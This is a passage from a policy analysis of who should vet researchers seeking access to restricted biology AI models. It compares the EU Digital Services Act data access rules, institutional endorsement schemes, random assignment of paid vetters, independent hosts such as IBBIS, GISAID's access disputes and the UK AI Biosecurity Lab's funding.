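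YODA exists because a company agreed to it, but Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires something similar by law. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and lets researchers apply for internal data to study the risks these services create for society. National regulators, not the platforms, vet the researchers. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland, makes the final decision.

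To qualify, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must also publish their results free of charge. After the regulator approves a request, the platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change it. The platform can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator then decides.

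This reverses the usual position of a rejected applicant, because a platform with a security objection has to explain it to an official who gains nothing from the answer. Platforms that break the rules can also be fined. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including failing to give researchers proper access to public data under another part of Article 40.

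The procedure is slow, because regulators have up to 80 working days (about 16 weeks) to decide on an application. It opened only in October 2025, so it has little track record. Vetting applicants who want to study a social network is also easier than vetting those who want to design proteins, because the regulator doesn't have to estimate how likely an applicant is to make a pathogen.

The Digital Services Act is a useful precedent for funding too. The European Commission charges the largest platforms an annual fee, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income, to cover the cost of supervising them. Because the fee is compulsory, a company can't avoid it by choosing a more lenient supervisor.

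#### Institutions that vouch for their own researchers

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know your scientist*, propose splitting the work between research institutions and the companies or organisations that host models. They borrow from the rules against money laundering, which make banks check who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions. Their scheme has three tiers:

- Researchers apply through their own institution, which confirms who they are, checks the purpose and vouches for them. The host accepts endorsements from institutions it trusts.
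- The host compares the model's outputs with known pathogens and can freeze a suspicious result until someone has reviewed it.
- The host watches each user's activity over time for anything that doesn't fit the stated purpose. A person must review the case before the host suspends anyone.

Suppose two researchers each generate sequences resembling influenza proteins. A reviewer would let the work continue if the researcher had declared a flu vaccine project, but the host would investigate further if the researcher was supposed to be analysing mitochondrial genomes.

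Universities know much more about their staff than an AI company could learn from a form. They also have reason to be careful, because misuse by one researcher could end access for the whole institution. Feldman and colleagues think hosts could start immediately, without new laws.

The scheme leaves part of the conflict in place because each host decides which institutions to trust. In deciding, it may consider "an existing relationship with the host", which a paying customer has. Company research divisions can also count as institutions, so a large drug company could vouch for its own scientists. A small biotechnology firm without the necessary administration would need a university to sponsor it, or might have to pay a third party to vouch for it, so it could end up explaining its secret project to two organisations instead of one.

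Affiliation is also weak evidence of good intentions. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biology requests, warns that users could share or fake their credentials. Institutions differ in how well they oversee their researchers.

#### Assigning and paying the vetters

If each developer chose its own outside vetter, the vetters would compete to please developers. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests a remedy. AI developers could pay into a central fund, which would assign each application at random to one of several vetting bodies, pay that body a flat fee and have some of the decisions rechecked.

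Assigning vetters at random and paying them a flat fee should work as well for AI as for factories, since neither depends on what the vetter is judging. Rechecking wouldn't work as well, because there is no true reading to compare a vetter's estimate with. The fund could partly make up for this by planting test applications with known faults, such as an invented institute or a forged grant.

Basic checks cost very little. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that checking a DNA company's customer cost $14.04 by hand and $1.18 with the best AI model and a human reviewer. It recommends leaving the final decision to people. Judging a research project would take much longer, so $500 per applicant is a safer guess. Checking 1,000 applicants would then cost $500,000, and rechecking a fifth of them would add $100,000. If 400 of the applicants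 became customers at $50,000 each, a 3% levy on their fees would cover the total.

Outside vetters could have the opposite bias to a seller's. They would get much of the blame if someone they approved caused an outbreak, and little credit if that person found a drug, so refusing would usually be safer for them. Publishing waiting times and refusal rates would put some pressure on them not to delay or refuse people without good reason. Including working biologists among the vetters would also help, because they know how a refusal can hold up research.

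### A separate host

The most thorough option is to give the model itself to another organisation. Microsoft and its partners gave another organisation the data and code from a study in which they used AI to redesign dangerous proteins such as ricin. They found that the new versions could get past the software that DNA companies use to detect dangerous orders, and worked confidentially with those companies to fix the problem before publishing the study in *Science* in October 2025.

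Publishing everything could have helped people get around the improved software. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the most sensitive material went instead to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Researchers tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. IBBIS sorts the data and code into tiers by hazard, and approved users sign agreements that include confidentiality terms.

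Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently, though it doesn't state the amount. Microsoft can't threaten to withhold next year's grant if it dislikes a decision, and it earns nothing from approvals. If IBBIS has to stop, trusted organisations are to take over. The arrangement also allows material to be released once the risk has passed. In principle this deals with all four interests, but this was an easy test because Microsoft wasn't selling the material and no drug programme depended on it.

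Running a model costs far more than looking after files. The hypothetical successor service described earlier, with eight chips and two staff, would cost about $680,000 a year. Funding it permanently would require a $17 million endowment that paid out 4% a year. Since most models go out of date within a few years, a five-year grant of $3.4 million would make more sense.

A separate host could also keep a company's research secret from the developer. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes trusted research environments, which already protect sensitive health records. Approved researchers run their code where the data is held, and only results that pass a check can leave. A host could run a restricted model in much the same way, so the developer would never see users' queries.

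The host's staff might still see the queries. Bloomfield and colleagues discuss confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide data even from system administrators. But that hardware isn't widely available to academics, and reliably hiding data throughout a research project is an unsolved problem. The host would also need a way to screen queries that its staff couldn't read.

#### Independent platforms

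Carter and Butchello see two kinds of platform that could take on models from many developers. One would serve an existing community, such as scientists with the same funder, whose members and projects would already be known. They think this would suit the riskiest tools. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations has committed to such a platform for its own tools. The other kind would be new, independent and open to a much wider public. Carter and Butchello think it would mostly suit lower-risk tools, where users want to compare many similar models in one place.

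If this is right, a broad independent platform, which seems the obvious fix for conflicts of interest, would mainly host models that need little vetting. The most dangerous models would go to smaller communities, where reviewers and applicants may be collaborators or competitors.

Carter and Butchello's interviewees expected a platform to be expensive, because it would need computing, software and user support for as long as it ran. The pair want funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. That may not be enough to persuade academics, since universities that reward open code don't necessarily give credit for a carefully restricted release.

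Some interviewees also doubted that scientists abroad would trust a platform run by the US government, and the Fable 5 suspension makes that concern seem reasonable. Placing copies of the model in several countries would help, but would also give thieves more places to steal the weights from.

A commercial cloud company would face fewer political difficulties. But Chan and colleagues describe cloud providers' customer checks as inconsistent, and a cloud company, like a developer, earns money from approvals.

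All these platforms work only if developers hand over their models. A university group with no money for vetting might gladly do so, and a funder could require it as a condition of a grant. But a company like Isomorphic has no reason to hand over its best model.

### When the gatekeeper has nothing to sell

GISAID, a non-profit database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, has faced complaints of arbitrary refusal even though it sells nothing. It opened in 2008, partly because many laboratories were reluctant to put their sequences in fully public archives, where others might publish findings from them first. Users register with an institutional email address and agree to terms under which they must credit the scientists who supplied the data and try to collaborate with them. These terms helped persuade laboratories around the world to share more than 15 million coronavirus sequences.

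In March 2023 an international group of scientists found data in the GISAID database from samples that Chinese researchers had collected at a Wuhan market linked to early COVID-19 cases. Some samples contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. After the group shared its analysis, GISAID accused the scientists of breaking its terms and cut off their access. The scientists denied breaking the terms and said they had offered to work with the Chinese team.

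A month later *Science* reported that other researchers had also lost access or struggled to get it, without a clear explanation. Some were afraid to criticise GISAID in case it cut them off. GISAID has defended its rules as protection for the people who supply the data, and without that protection some of them might stop sharing.

GISAID earned nothing by excluding anyone, but it had to keep its data suppliers happy, and researchers complained that they couldn't tell who made its decisions. A separate host for biology models would likewise have to satisfy the developers who supplied them. A mistaken refusal could also do more damage, because a laboratory that OpenAI wrongly refuses can apply to Anthropic, while one refused by a platform hosting most of the restricted models would have few alternatives. Such a host would need an outside appeals panel at least as much as a company does.

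### Public bodies and company credits

A government could set up a host or vetting body, but that body might depend on AI companies for models and money. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab gives some idea of how this could happen. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced £100 million of public money for the lab, plus commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee.

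The companies are providing their two-thirds in kind. OpenAI is offering £100 million in computing and model credits, with trusted access through its biodefence programme. Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, trusted access and technical support. Credits probably cost the companies less than their stated value, and the lab can spend them only with the company that gave them. After a few years of building its methods around Claude or GPT-Rosalind, the lab might find it hard to switch.

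The lab's announced work is detecting outbreaks earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office gives it no role in assessing companies' models or vetting their users. For now it is an unusually favoured customer, not a regulator, so it doesn't have to judge its own donors.

The lab would be in that position if the government later asked it to vet applicants, which the government would be tempted to do because the lab will employ people who understand both AI and biology. The lab would then judge the access decisions of companies that could reduce its credits or slow down its support. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, quotes praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to advise the prime minister on AI. Such moves between government and industry are common and often useful, but they make written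 rules about what donors can influence more important.

If the lab ever took on that role, the companies should pay cash into a fund they couldn't withdraw from, and the lab should publish its agreements with them.

Britain has a separate body for testing models, the AI Security Institute. Rishi Sunak, who created it as prime minister, said that companies "can’t be left to mark their own homework", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing in April 2026, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. It has the independence and some of the skill a vetting body would need. But other governments didn't get the same access, so even government testing seems to depend partly on whom the developer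 lets in.

### One rival applicant under each option

Suppose a 12-person company wants to use a hosted protein model, at $50,000 a year, to design an antibody for a lung disease. Its chance of misusing the model is 1 in 100,000, half of society's limit in the earlier example, so a neutral reviewer would approve it. But the developer's sister company is working on the same disease, and helping the applicant would cost their corporate group an expected $1 million in lost drug profits.

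With an internal wall, the safety staff approve the application without knowing about the sister company's programme. Managers can still turn the applicant away as a competitor, but they would find it harder to call the refusal a safety decision because their own safety staff have approved the application in writing.

Under recusal, an outsider decides whether to approve the application instead of the developer. This depends on the law firm noticing that the applicant's work overlaps with one of the developer's own programmes. The firm might miss the overlap if the developer has listed its programme as "asthma" and the applicant has written "inflammation of the airways".

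An appeals panel would probably reach the right answer too late. If the developer takes 30 days to refuse access and the panel takes another 60 to overturn the refusal, the applicant loses three months. At $250,000 a month for salaries and laboratory costs, the delay costs $750,000, or 15 times the fee for the model. A large drug company could absorb that, but a small one might run out of money.

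Outside vetting works only if companies are eligible. YODA would turn this applicant away because its purpose is commercial, and a researcher with its commercial ties would fail Article 40's independence test. Under the proposal from Feldman and colleagues, the applicant would probably need a sponsor, and a university might ask for a share of the antibody in return. A neutral vetter without these restrictions would approve the applicant, but the developer could then charge it $1 million or give it an old version of the model. The contract would therefore have to guarantee approved users the same version, speed and prices. Illumina offered its customers similar guarantees, but the FTC considered them inadequate.

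A separate host would protect the applicant best. It would have no drug programme and no reason to delay the application, and it could keep the applicant's antibody designs from the developer. But the developer would be unlikely to hand over a model that is so valuable to its sister company unless a law or a funder required it.

The most realistic arrangement for this applicant is for an outside vetter to decide whether the company is safe, and for the developer to decide separately, in its own name, whether to do business with it. The developer may still refuse, but the company can then tell its investors that it passed the safety review and was refused because it is a competitor, and it can start work with Boltz-2 the same week.
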